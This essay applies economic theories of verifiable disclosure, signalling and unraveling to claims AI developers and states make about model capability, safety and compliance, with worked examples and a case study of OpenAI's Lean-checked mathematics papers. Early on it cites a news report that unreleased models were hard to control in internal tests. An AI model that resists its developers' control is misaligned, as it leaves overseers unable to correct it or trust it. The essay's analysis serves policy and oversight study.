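# Verifiable disclosure and unraveling applied to AI capability claims

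## What do AI developers and states know that others cannot see, and how can they show it?

Verifiable disclosure is the release of information in a form that its audience can check. A party that communicates this way may stay silent or be vague, but it cannot lie. Economists developed the theory in the early 1980s to study sellers and buyers. Its best-known result, unraveling, is that under certain conditions nearly every seller reveals what it knows, because buyers treat silence as bad news. Researchers have since applied the theory to financial reporting and to bargaining between hostile parties. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies and governments that build the most capable systems know things about them that outsiders cannot see, and because AI may soon make many of those things much easier to check.

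Economists use the term private information for something one party knows about itself that the other parties do not. An AI developer has a lot of it between training a model and releasing it. Its staff have tested the model and know roughly how well it writes software or finds security flaws, and how reliably it follows instructions. Customers, regulators and rival developers know only the models on sale. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that these two American developers have models far more powerful than their public ones, that the models have been hard to control in internal tests, and that many employees doubt the companies could release the strongest of them safely. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios, but readers cannot check their accounts by running the models themselves.

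The gap between what developers have and what they show has varied. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the first and largest stage of its training) about seven months before releasing it, and kept its later reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* by the AI safety group Redwood Research. Redwood thought that competition had since pushed companies to release quickly, so insiders no longer had much of a head start. The Axios report suggests that they now do. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* had already pointed to an exception in 2025, when OpenAI planned to hold back for months a model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's leading mathematics competition.

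Economists would call the developer a sender, the party that holds the private information. A customer, regulator or rival is a receiver, the party that must act on what it hears or fails to hear. The sender's type is the private fact that matters to the receiver, such as how capable or safe the sender's AI is. A type can also include intentions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it were to build AI that outperforms humans at most mental work. They define the relevant type as how far the United States would want to use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival. They add that a state's type can change when new people take office or when having such power changes what leaders want, a complication that most formal models leave out.

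### What hidden information costs

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), used the example of used cars to show how hidden information can destroy a market. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at exactly its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car could be sold at a profit if everyone could see its quality. But suppose only the owners can see it. At a price of 1, owners keep any car with quality above 1. The cars on offer then have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth only 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1. Lowering the price does not help, because owners of the best remaining cars then keep them too. At any price *p* up to 2, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which a buyer values at three-quarters of *p*, so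 nobody trades.

That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing what it does and the parties' beliefs match how everyone behaves. Buyers expect bad cars, so owners of good cars stay out of the market, which makes the buyers' expectation correct. Akerlof put the average loss at half a unit of value per car. He counted this lost honest business as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to the money that cheated buyers lose.

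The market for AI models is not in that state, because a customer can try a released model for an afternoon and learn a fair amount about what it can do. Safety is harder for customers to judge, like the quality of a used car. Few could tell a developer that spent six months on safeguards from one that spent a week, so they have little reason to pay the careful one more. Akerlof noticed that in such markets a seller who offers good quality bears the cost, while the return goes mostly to the whole group of sellers by raising its average reputation. If the same holds for AI safety, developers will invest too little in it even when customers would pay for more.

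Hidden information can prevent trade, and between armed rivals it can also lead to war. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting, provided they can divide what they are fighting over and neither likes risk for its own sake. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. One reason is that a state may be unable to commit itself to keeping the bargain later. The other is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. A state may win concessions by seeming stronger or more determined than it is. It may also gain by hiding its strength, if showing it would help the enemy prepare.

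Fearon found both problems in the historical record. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to say so whether or not it would fight. Their foreign secretary had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the problem was concealment. Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan and made no real compromises. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but to convince the Russians it would have had to show them much of what it planned to use against them. A government that had used AI to find a way into a rival's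 military networks would face much the same problem, because proving it would show the rival which vulnerability to fix.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies this account to advanced AI systems that bargain with one another. Clifton argues that private information can explain a costly fight only if something also stops the parties from disclosing it, either because they lack the technical means to prove what they know or because they would lose by proving it.

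### Cheap talk, costly signals and verifiable disclosure

The Russian warning was cheap talk, a message that nobody can check and whose sender gives up nothing by sending it. A chief executive's remark to investors that an unreleased model is a year ahead of every competitor's is also cheap talk. The head of a company that had fallen behind would like to say the same thing, so investors who know this should learn little from the remark. In Fearon's model, when a state can announce which interests it would fight for without giving anything up, the announcement does not change its rival's demands, as long as the rival is not choosing among demands at random. Cheap talk can convey more when the two sides want similar things. A developer that warns another about an attack on software they both use has no obvious reason to lie, so the other has good reason to listen.

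A costly signal is an action worth taking only for those who have the quality it signals. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with education. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would net 0.5 (2 minus 1.5) with the education, so they skip it and take the wage of 1. More productive workers net 1.25 (2 minus 0.75) with it, so they get it. These choices confirm the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive, so the arrangement lasts. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would also separate the two groups. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice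 and the employer would learn nothing.

This can be a wasteful way to find things out, because education in Spence's example adds nothing to what a worker can do. With the education requirement at 1.5, even the productive workers would be better off if nobody studied and the employer paid everyone the average, unless the less productive made up more than three-quarters of the workforce.

Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, gave an AI example in a 2023 brief. Anthropic held back its model Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and so gave up sales and attention it could not recover later. They read the delay as evidence that Anthropic was willing to stay out of a rush to market. By Spence's condition, the strength of this evidence depends on how much more waiting hurts a reckless developer than a careful one. It seems plausible that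 waiting does hurt a reckless developer more, but an outsider could also have supposed that the model was not ready.

States have a harder time sending credible signals. The standard method is what political scientists call tying hands, such as making a public pledge that would damage the government's reputation if it broke its word. Patell and Guest doubt that such penalties are large enough when very powerful AI is at stake. An aggressive state could pledge restraint, wait until it had an overwhelming advantage, and then break its word because the damage to its reputation would matter little by then. Forfeiting a sum of money that seems large today might also matter little to a country that AI had made vastly richer. They think reassurance is more feasible when adversaries are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, because a modest signal may then be enough to keep them from attacking.

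Verifiable disclosure is credible because someone can check the message, so the sender does not have to sacrifice anything to be believed. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a diamond seller who states the weight of a stone in writing and takes it back if an objective party finds that it weighs less. The seller of a one-ounce diamond can say nothing or truthfully say that it weighs at least half an ounce, but weighing the stone would expose a claim of two ounces. Similarly, an AI developer can let an outside evaluator run an agreed test of hacking skill on an unreleased model and publish the score. The developer can decline to have the model tested on biology, or can release only the fact that the score exceeded some level, but it cannot pass off a score of 60 as 90.

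Whether a statement can be verified depends partly on its wording. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which can be checked, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which can't be because nobody has defined "best". "Our model is safe" is unverifiable for the same reason, but a developer could make the much narrower claim that "our model refused 990 of these 1,000 requests", which is specific enough to check. When quality is too hard to describe or check, Grossman's seller can still offer a guarantee against some observable event. A carmaker that can't prove its build quality can promise to pay for breakdowns, and an AI developer could likewise promise to pay for specified kinds of damage.

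Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, reviews models of this kind, also called persuasion games, and opens with a company trying to attract investors with an audited financial statement, a forecast and a demonstration of new technology. Real communication often mixes checkable and uncheckable material like this, and much of it falls between the two. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models this intermediate case. A sender of type *t* that claims to be type *t*′ incurs a cost *kC*(*t*′, *t*), where *C* rises more and more steeply as the claim moves away from the truth and *k* scales the cost. When *k* is zero, the model is one of cheap talk, and as *k* grows without limit, senders come close to telling the truth.

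For intermediate values of *k*, almost every sender exaggerates. Receivers expect this and mark claims down, so a sender that told the exact truth would seem worse than it is. But the scale of possible claims has a top, and the better types crowd together there, so receivers can't tell them apart. Much of what AI developers publish about their own test results probably falls in this intermediate range of *k*, because customers may catch an inflated score after release, but not always and not at once.

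### Four kinds of claim about AI

Developers and states make several kinds of claims about AI, and a check that settles one kind may be irrelevant to another. A capability claim is about what an AI system can or cannot do. OpenAI made one when it said that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level in mathematics. The evidence that a model can do something is a success under conditions that rule out cheating.

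A developer's claim that its model cannot do something, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon, is also a capability claim, but the evidence for it is the model's failure in tests. The strength of that evidence depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the best performance a model is capable of during a test. Testers who make little effort will see a model fail at many things it can do. The developer may also be wrong in good faith, since its private information is better than anyone else's but incomplete.

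"Our safeguards hold" is a safety claim: a claim that a system, or the way it is run, keeps some harm unlikely. The model may still be able to do X, but the developer is saying that filters, monitoring or training will stop users from getting X out of it, or stop it from doing X unprompted. The difference between this and a claim that the model cannot do X matters if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The thief can run the model without the filters and monitoring, and may be able to train away the refusals. If the model never had the capability, the thief could not use it for X, at least without further training.

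The claim "We are keeping to the agreed limit" is about the conduct of a company or a government. The limit might be a cap on the computing power for any one training run, or a promise to wait some months before using a new model to build the next. An inspector could test every model a state presented and still learn nothing about a training run in a building the state had not disclosed.

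## Why does silence become bad news when claims can be checked?

A developer that can prove how capable its model is can also say nothing, and outsiders must then decide how to interpret its silence. Grossman argued that they should assume the worst, and explained why with boxes of apples. Customers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, but only the seller knows the number. The seller cannot print anything false on the box, but it can print the exact number, print something vaguer such as "at least three apples", or leave the box blank.

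A customer who sees a blank box should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have printed "at least three" and charged more. Similarly, a box marked "at least six" must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven". Customers take every label to mean the lowest number consistent with it, so the seller does best to print the highest number that is true.

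### Five levels of capability

Grossman's customers jump straight to the conclusion of a chain of reasoning, but a smaller example shows the steps. Suppose a developer has an unreleased model at one of five capability levels, numbered 1 to 5, and a customer thinks all five are equally likely. The customer pays a price equal to the level it expects, so a model known to be at level 4 sells for 4. The developer knows the model's level and can either prove it for free or stay silent.

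Suppose the customer at first draws no conclusion from silence. It expects a silent developer to be at the average level, which is 3, and pays 3. A developer at level 4 or 5 can get more by proving its level, so it does. The remaining silent developers can only be at levels 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the customer lowers its price to 2. A developer at level 3 had nothing to gain from proving its level when the price for silence was 3, but now it has a reason to. The table follows this reasoning to its end.

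| Levels still silent | What silence is worth | Levels that now reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

A developer at level 1 gets 1 whether or not it reveals its level, so it may as well stay silent. The steps need not take time. A customer that has already worked through the reasoning will pay 1 for a silent developer's model from the start, so every developer above level 1 will reveal its level at once. If customers draw conclusions more slowly, the process might take months.

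No other outcome can last. If sellers at two or more levels stay silent, the customer pays the average value of that group. A seller at the highest of those levels has a model worth more than the average, and so would do better to reveal. This holds whatever odds the customer gives each level. Suppose the customer is 90% sure that the model is at level 5 and gives each of the other four levels a 2.5% chance. The customer would at first pay 4.75 for a silent seller's model, but a seller at level 5 still does better by revealing. The average of the remaining levels is 2.5, so sellers at levels 3 and 4 reveal, and those at level 2 follow as before.

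Developers at levels 1 and 2 would prefer that nobody could check claims, because all five levels would then sell for 3. With free checking, level 5 gains 2 and level 4 gains 1, while level 2 loses 1 and level 1 loses 2. Level 3 sells for the same price as before but has to prove its level to keep it. The developer at level 2 also proves its level, because the customer would otherwise assume the model was worse. Unraveling therefore leads developers of mediocre models to disclose, not just those with the best ones.

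Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, described the process with labour-market examples and wrote that certification "unravels from the top down". In Akerlof's used-car market, the owners of the best cars also act first, but they do so by leaving the market. If they and the other owners could instead prove the quality of their cars through certification, a car of quality 1 could sell for anything between 1 and 1.5, and the market would recover the lost half unit of value per car.

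### Grossman's proof

The five-level developer could only prove its exact level or say nothing. Grossman's formal model also allows any vague but true statement. Let *q* be the product's quality and *p*(*q*) the price that a buyer who knew the quality would pay, with a different price for each quality. To make a disclosure, the seller names a set *D* of possible qualities and states that *q* is in it. Full disclosure is a set with one member, and silence is the set of all possible qualities. Let *P*(*D*) be the price buyers pay after hearing *D*, given what they infer from it.

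A disclosure *D* by a seller of quality *q* must satisfy two conditions:

- *q* ∈ *D*: the set must contain the true quality, because the seller cannot lie.
- *P*(*D*) ≥ *p*(*q*): the price must be at least what full disclosure would bring, because the seller could always have disclosed fully instead.

Suppose a high-quality seller and a low-quality seller would both choose the same *D*. Buyers can't tell which one they face, so they pay a price at which they break even on average. The high-quality seller then gets less than *p*(*q*), which violates the second condition. So no two qualities can share a disclosure, and buyers can work out the true quality from whatever the seller states.

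Buyers can infer a seller's exact quality even if the seller states it only vaguely. "At least six" is as informative as "six" if only a seller with six apples would print it. If a developer reports only that its model scored "above 60" on a test of hacking skill, a reader who follows Grossman should assume a score barely above 60. The same reasoning applies if a seller states that its quality is 3, 6 or 7. Buyers can rule out 7, because a seller with 7 would have said so, and then rule out 6 for the same reason, which leaves 3.

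Buyers can reason this way without any experience of the seller, as long as they understand that it wants a high price. In Spence's model of education, by contrast, employers rely on knowing how productive workers with each amount of education turn out to be. Grossman assumed that buyers have never dealt with the seller before and never will again, because this gives the seller the most reason to mislead. His argument therefore suits new AI models, which have no track record. Grossman also considered sellers who make claims without backing them. When checking is free, buyers treat an unbacked claim as a lie, so the seller does no better than if it had said nothing. The same would apply to a developer that published an impressive score but refused to let anyone rerun the test.

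### Good news, bad news and extreme scepticism

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result in the same year and gave a precise meaning to the words in his title. An observation is good news about quality if it becomes more likely as quality rises, and bad news if it becomes less likely. It is neutral if it is equally likely at every level. To compare two observations *x* and *y*, take any high quality *H* and any low quality *L*, and write *f*(*x*|*H*) for the probability of seeing *x* when quality is *H*. Then *x* is more favourable than *y* if

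*f*(*x*|*H*) / *f*(*x*|*L*) > *f*(*y*|*H*) / *f*(*y*|*L*)

for every such pair. Milgrom proved that this is the same as a statement about beliefs: whatever uncertain beliefs people start with, *x* leaves them more optimistic than *y* would.

Milgrom's example of good news is a period without failure in a system whose failure rate is unknown. Such news can be weak evidence. Suppose a well-guarded AI system has a 99% chance of getting through a month without a serious incident, and a badly guarded one has a 90% chance. After a month without one, the odds that the system is well guarded rise by only a tenth.

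Under this definition, silence is neutral when developers at all five levels stay silent, because it is equally likely at every level. Once developers at levels 4 and 5 reveal their levels, silence can come only from the lower three, so it becomes bad news. This is true even if a silent developer has not changed its behavior, because a better developer in its place would now have revealed its level.

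Milgrom applied the idea to a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them, and his commission rises with the amount the buyer buys. He ends up revealing everything relevant. He never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would, since he could give the full data instead. So the buyer's estimates are never too low. A rational buyer's estimates are also correct on average, so they can't be too high either. In the five-level example, every developer gets a price at least equal to its level, and prices and levels both average 3, so every price must exactly equal the developer's level.

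Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", and it depends partly on the buyer acting on what it hears. There is another equilibrium in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman, knowing this, reports nothing useful. Milgrom dismissed it as unnatural, because the buyer would be ignoring precise information that it could use. He ruled it out by requiring the buyer to respond to any report in its own best interest. Real institutions may not meet that requirement. For example, a government purchasing office whose rules forbade it to consider safety tests would give developers no reason to submit any.

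The buyer also has to be able to detect withholding. In Milgrom's model, the salesman can prove both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." An AI developer that has published no result for a dangerous skill may never have run the test, and a later section covers what happens when outsiders can't tell whether it did.

In another version of the model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything unreported is no better than the worst of those. Suppose a developer has run 20 comparable tests and its announcement has room for five. Readers should assume that none of the other 15 scores is higher than the lowest of the five. The selection doesn't deceive them, but they learn less than they would from all 20 scores. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which studies AI as a possible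 market for lemons, describes suppliers that highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations and safety risks, and argues that this benefits them when no enforceable rules prevent it. If it does, many readers must be less sceptical than Milgrom's buyer.

### Why one seller is enough

Grossman thought it fairly obvious that sellers in a competitive market reveal their quality, because a good seller who might be mistaken for a bad one will prove the difference and charge more. He was more interested in a seller with no competitors. Buyers know least about new products, and a new product often comes from a single firm that holds a patent or has moved faster than everyone else. An AI developer is in this position when only its model can do some valuable task.

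A monopolist also reveals its quality. The five-level example has only one developer, which reveals because the customer suspects that its model might be worse than it is. In their review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) likewise argue that the logic extends from competitive markets to monopoly because sceptical consumers drive disclosure. In *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, Hart and Grossman (1980) had already obtained a narrower version of the result for bids to buy companies, and Grossman then generalized it.

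Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between interested parties helps a decision maker. They found that it may be unnecessary if the decision maker understands the parties' motives and knows which facts are relevant. Without that understanding, competition is generally not enough, but it helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, a regulator may not know which tests developers could have run. Two developers that both want light regulation might each leave out the same worrying result, and the regulator would not think to ask for it. A group opposed to the model's release would have good reason to raise the result, but could do so only if it had access to the evidence.

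### What the argument assumes

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic result and call many of them strong. Each sets a specific condition that an AI claim would have to meet for the result to apply.

| Assumption | What it would mean for an AI claim |
|---|---|
| Quality lies on one well-defined scale | Everyone accepts a single measure, such as the success rate on an agreed set of hacking tasks |
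| Sellers have complete, private information about their own quality | The developer's tests have found everything the model can do, and outsiders cannot find out for themselves |
| Disclosure costs nothing | Proving the claim takes no money or time and exposes no secrets |
| The seller is a monopolist, or sellers compete without reacting to one another | Rival developers do not change their prices or plans in response to what one of them reveals |
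| Buyers will pay something for any improvement | A score of 91 is worth more than a score of 90, even to a customer whose work needs only 80 |
| Buyers are all alike | All customers value the claimed ability equally |
| Buyers have correct expectations about undisclosed quality | Outsiders correctly judge which models a silent developer might have |
| The distribution of quality is public knowledge | Outsiders know what levels are possible and how common each one is |

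A failed assumption does not always stop unraveling. If disclosure has a small cost, the best types may still disclose while those near the bottom stay silent. But AI claims fit most of the assumptions poorly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which concerns models that developers use inside their own companies, warns that information about capabilities can expose a developer's strategy and how it allocates its computing power. It proposes giving some details to auditors and regulators first and publishing them after a short delay, and replacing detailed computing figures with summaries. Such measures would reduce the cost of disclosure but not eliminate it.

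Competition can keep sellers from disclosing even when disclosure is free. Dranove and Jin describe models of two firms that both stay silent because revealing which product is better would intensify price competition. The better firm would win some customers by revealing, but it could lose more from the resulting lower prices. Two AI developers with similar models might reason the same way if customers who are unsure which is better tend to stay with the one they already use.

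The assumption about the distribution of quality matters because a disclosure can change what buyers believe about a whole industry. The odds made no difference in the five-level example because the customer already knew what the levels were and what each was worth. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, all of whom were reluctant to discuss long-term harm even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others. A maker that proved its brand was the least harmful would have reminded smokers that every brand was harmful. An AI developer might similarly hesitate to prove that its model is the hardest to misuse for making weapons, because many customers and voters would learn from the announcement that such misuse is possible.

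### When the receiver is an opponent

So far the receiver has been a buyer who pays a higher price for good news. Clifton describes a version for parties that might fight each other. Each side privately knows its own strength, which could be military power, determination or the credibility of its commitments. Each assumes that an opponent that has not proved its strength is weak.

When claims can be checked, the strongest parties reveal their strength, because a weaker opponent that sees the proof will give in without a fight. Silent parties can then no longer pass for the strongest, so the next-strongest have nothing to gain from hiding. They reveal too, so that opponents who are weak enough will back down. The same reasoning applies to the parties just below them, and so on. For example, a state with AI that could repel almost any attack on its computer networks might demonstrate it so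 that rivals would stop trying. A state with middling defences would then have to show them too, or rivals would assume it had none.

If unraveling is complete, each side knows how strong the other is. This removes private information, one of Fearon's two causes of war, but leaves the other, the problem of commitment. Weak states can no longer win concessions by seeming strong, much as the developers at levels 1 and 2 could no longer get the price of 3.

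Scepticism about silence is more dangerous between governments than in a market, where a buyer that wrongly assumes the worst about a product misses a good purchase. A government that wrongly assumes a silent rival is weak may refuse to compromise and end up in a war it could have avoided. Russia's leaders made that mistake about Japan before 1904. Clifton notes that the conditions for unraveling do not always hold even when disclosure is feasible, and they did not hold for Japan, which had good reason to conceal its strength.

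## Which AI claims can be proved, and to whom are they good news?

The developers in the five-level example could prove exactly how capable their models were, and all wanted them to seem as capable as possible. Real developers often can't prove what they most want others to believe, and they may have several audiences that hope to hear different things. Either problem can stop unraveling, even when checking is free.

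### Proving a minimum and proving a maximum

If a model finds a new flaw in a web browser, that proves it is at least this capable. To prove that it is at most this capable, someone would have to show that no better way of eliciting its abilities exists. Cabau and Li (2023) describe the same asymmetry in everyday settings, where people can prove that they have a qualification but not that they lack one, and an auditor can prove that a company's accounts contain an error but not that they contain none.

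The asymmetry doesn't prevent unraveling when developers want to seem capable. If developers at the five levels can prove only a minimum, every developer above level 1 still reveals its level. The claim "at least 4" identifies level 4, just as "at least six" identified a box of six apples.

Suppose a regulator replaces the customer, and its restrictions cost a developer an amount equal to the level the regulator expects. Every developer would then like to seem weak. The developer at level 1 can prove only "at least 1", which is true of all five, so it can't distinguish itself from the others. If the regulator took silence to mean level 1, developers at the other four levels would stay silent too, and the regulator would usually be wrong. In equilibrium, the restrictions cost every developer 3, the average level. The developer at level 1 pays 2 more than it would if the regulator knew each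 developer's level, and the one at level 5 pays 2 less.

*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) sets out the evidence that full disclosure generally requires. Each type must be able to prove that it belongs to some group in which no other member would want to be mistaken for it. If everyone wants to seem strong, a level 3 type can do this by proving "at least 3", because types at levels 4 and 5 don't want to be mistaken for level 3. If everyone wants to seem weak, it needs to prove "at most 3" instead. If any type lacks such evidence, no equilibrium reveals every type.

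A developer that can't prove good news may also have little reason to look for it. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) models a sender that can investigate in secret before it speaks. If the sender can't prove anything better than what the receiver already believes, then in one equilibrium it learns and reports nothing, and no other equilibrium is better for the sender. A developer that wants a regulator to think its model harmless might therefore not test it for dangerous skills at all. But if the sender can prove better news than the receiver expects, it reveals everything it learns, even when its evidence is incomplete.

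Claims about safety and conduct also divide into minimums and maximums.

| Claim | What would prove it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model can find flaws in software | It finds one | Minimum |
| The model cannot help a novice make a weapon | No prompt or training method gets the help out of it | Maximum |
| The safeguards stop nearly all misuse | No method of attack succeeds more than rarely | Maximum |
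| The developer put at least 20 people to work on safeguards for six months | Staff and project records | Minimum |
| A state has kept to a limit on training runs | No larger run has taken place anywhere | Maximum |

Most of the claims that would reassure a regulator or a rival state put an upper limit on what an AI system can do or be made to do. These are hard to prove. One successful attack proves that a set of safeguards has a hole, but no single demonstration can prove that it has none. A failed attack is still some evidence, especially if the attackers were skilled and tried hard (a later section considers how AI might help to test such upper limits). Developers can prove effort more easily than safety, so if customers care about effort and records are hard to fake, developers may start to disclose how much they spend on safeguards well before they can prove how well the safeguards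 work.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI gave a large demonstration of the minimum that one of its models could do. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45% of the 722 papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Because anyone can run that check, OpenAI could prove what its model had done without giving outsiders access to it.

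Readers still have to check what the code proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, advises them to run some tests first when an AI has written the code, and notes that in many cases nobody has yet done this systematically for OpenAI's papers. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, Xena counted 290 results with Lean code and found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered more. Checking proofs in Lean is still valuable. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

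A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but not who found the proof or how. OpenAI reported that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and it published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Outsiders have to take these details largely on trust. They need less trust to believe that the model found the proofs, because it is hard to see how human mathematicians could have secretly produced so many new results at once.

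Outsiders learn much less from the problems that the model didn't solve. The model might solve some of them with thirty hours instead of three, or with a better prompt. The results show a customer whether the model is good at mathematics, but they give a government worried about the most the model could do only a lower bound.

### When an audience has few choices

More mathematical ability is good news to almost any customer. But even when everyone agrees on what counts as good news, disclosure can stay vague if the receiver has only a few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on.

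In a simpler case, a hospital decides whether to license an AI model. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the hospital buys if it expects quality of at least 0.75. Every developer with quality of 0.5 or more proves only "at least 0.5". Their average quality is 0.75, so the hospital buys. Developers at 0.75 or above gain nothing by proving more, because the hospital is already buying. Those between 0.5 and 0.75 make sales that they would lose if the hospital knew their exact quality.

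Grossman's customers would have read "at least 0.5" as exactly 0.5. That would be a mistake here, because much better developers make the same statement. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this example, so we can't tell from theory alone which equilibrium will occur. Regulators who can only approve or reject a model are in much the same position as the hospital.

### Audiences that want opposite things

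The obstacle is greater when one audience rewards what another punishes. Suppose a developer's model has either high or low capability, and investors and regulators are both watching. Investors put in 10 if they are sure capability is high and nothing if they are sure it is low. Regulators restrict only high-capability models. The restrictions would cost a developer with a high-capability model 12, because it would have to hold back a valuable product, but would cost one with a low-capability model only 2, because it has less to hold back. These invented figures give the following net results.

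| True type | Result if others think it is low | Result if others think it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 8 |
| High | 0 | −2 |

Each type would like to be mistaken for the other. Suppose that both could prove their type for free and did so in equilibrium. Silence would then have to be worse than disclosure for each. Let *q* be the probability investors and regulators assign to a silent developer being the high type, and suppose that both respond in proportion to *q*. The payoff from silence is then 8*q* for the low type and −2*q* for the high type.

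- The low type gets 0 by disclosing, so it discloses only if 8*q* ≤ 0, which requires *q* = 0.
- The high type gets −2 by disclosing, so it discloses only if −2*q* ≤ −2, which requires *q* = 1.

No value of *q* meets both conditions, so full disclosure is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for both types to stay silent. If they are equally common, the low type gets 4 from silence and the high type gets −1, more than either would get by disclosing. In the five-level example the best developers gained from free checking, but here neither type wants to use it, and a developer or state might even cultivate ambiguity. The audiences are worse off, because investors put 5 into every developer, including those that deserve nothing, and regulators restrict weak models too much and strong ones too little.

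This result depends on investors and regulators drawing the same conclusion from silence. If investors assumed that a silent developer was low while regulators assumed it was high, silence would give the low type −2 and the high type −12, and both would disclose. Hagenbach and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that when a player publicly departs from full disclosure, everyone else attributes the departure to the same type. Real institutions may not be so consistent, since a cautious investor and a cautious regulator guard against opposite mistakes.

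### Worst-case types

Hagenbach and colleagues explain such failures with what they call a worst-case type, a member of a group that no other member would want to be mistaken for. A sceptical audience attributes any vague message to the worst-case type among those that could have sent it. In the five-level example, this is always the lowest of the levels that could have sent the message. In the example with investors and regulators, the group made up of both types has no worst-case type, so a sceptical audience has none to attribute a vague message to.

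They draw the incentives as arrows, each running from one type to another it would like to pass for. If the arrows never form a circle, every group of types has a worst-case type, and full disclosure is an equilibrium as long as the types have the evidence they need. The low and high types above form the smallest possible circle.

Two audiences with opposed interests don't always create a circle in which each type wants to pass for the other. If restrictions reduce both types' payoffs by 2, both want to seem high, and silence would suggest low capability as usual. If restrictions reduce both payoffs by 12, both want to seem low. Silence would then suggest high capability, and a low type would disclose if it could prove an upper limit on its capability. The circle appears only because restrictions hurt the high type so much more than the low type. Hagenbach and colleagues prove that there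 is no circle if, whenever one type would gain by seeming more capable, every type above it would gain from the same change. This condition can fail when rules burden the most capable models most, because weak developers may then want to seem strong while strong ones want to seem weak.

The search for such conditions began with *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (Seidmann and Winter, 1997), which extended the full-disclosure result to senders whose ideal response varies with their type. Milgrom's salesman, by contrast, always wants the buyer to buy more, whatever the quality of the product. A developer bidding for government work might want to seem one level better than it is, but no more, because a bigger exaggeration would win it a contract that it couldn't fulfil. Since no developer wants to seem weaker than it is, the lowest level in any group is still the worst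 case, and full disclosure is still an equilibrium. Mathis, in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, generalized their result to senders that can prove only part of what they claim.

A harsh response to silence can sometimes lead to disclosure even without a worst-case type. Hagenbach and colleagues give the example of an adviser who has evidence for one of two policies and a hidden preference for one of them. If the adviser withholds the evidence, the decision maker can't tell which policy it supports. But the adviser will reveal it if silence leads the decision maker to keep the status quo and the adviser likes the status quo less than either policy. Similarly, if regulators blocked every undocumented model, so that silence gave either type of developer a payoff of −3, the low type would disclose to get 0 and the high type to get −2. The threat works only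 if regulators would carry it out. In the adviser example, the decision maker must like the status quo at least as much as a random choice between the policies.

Laboratory evidence fits this account fairly well. In Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed fully, while others sent vague messages. Receivers did worse and senders did better in games with a circle.

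### When a developer knows more than it can prove

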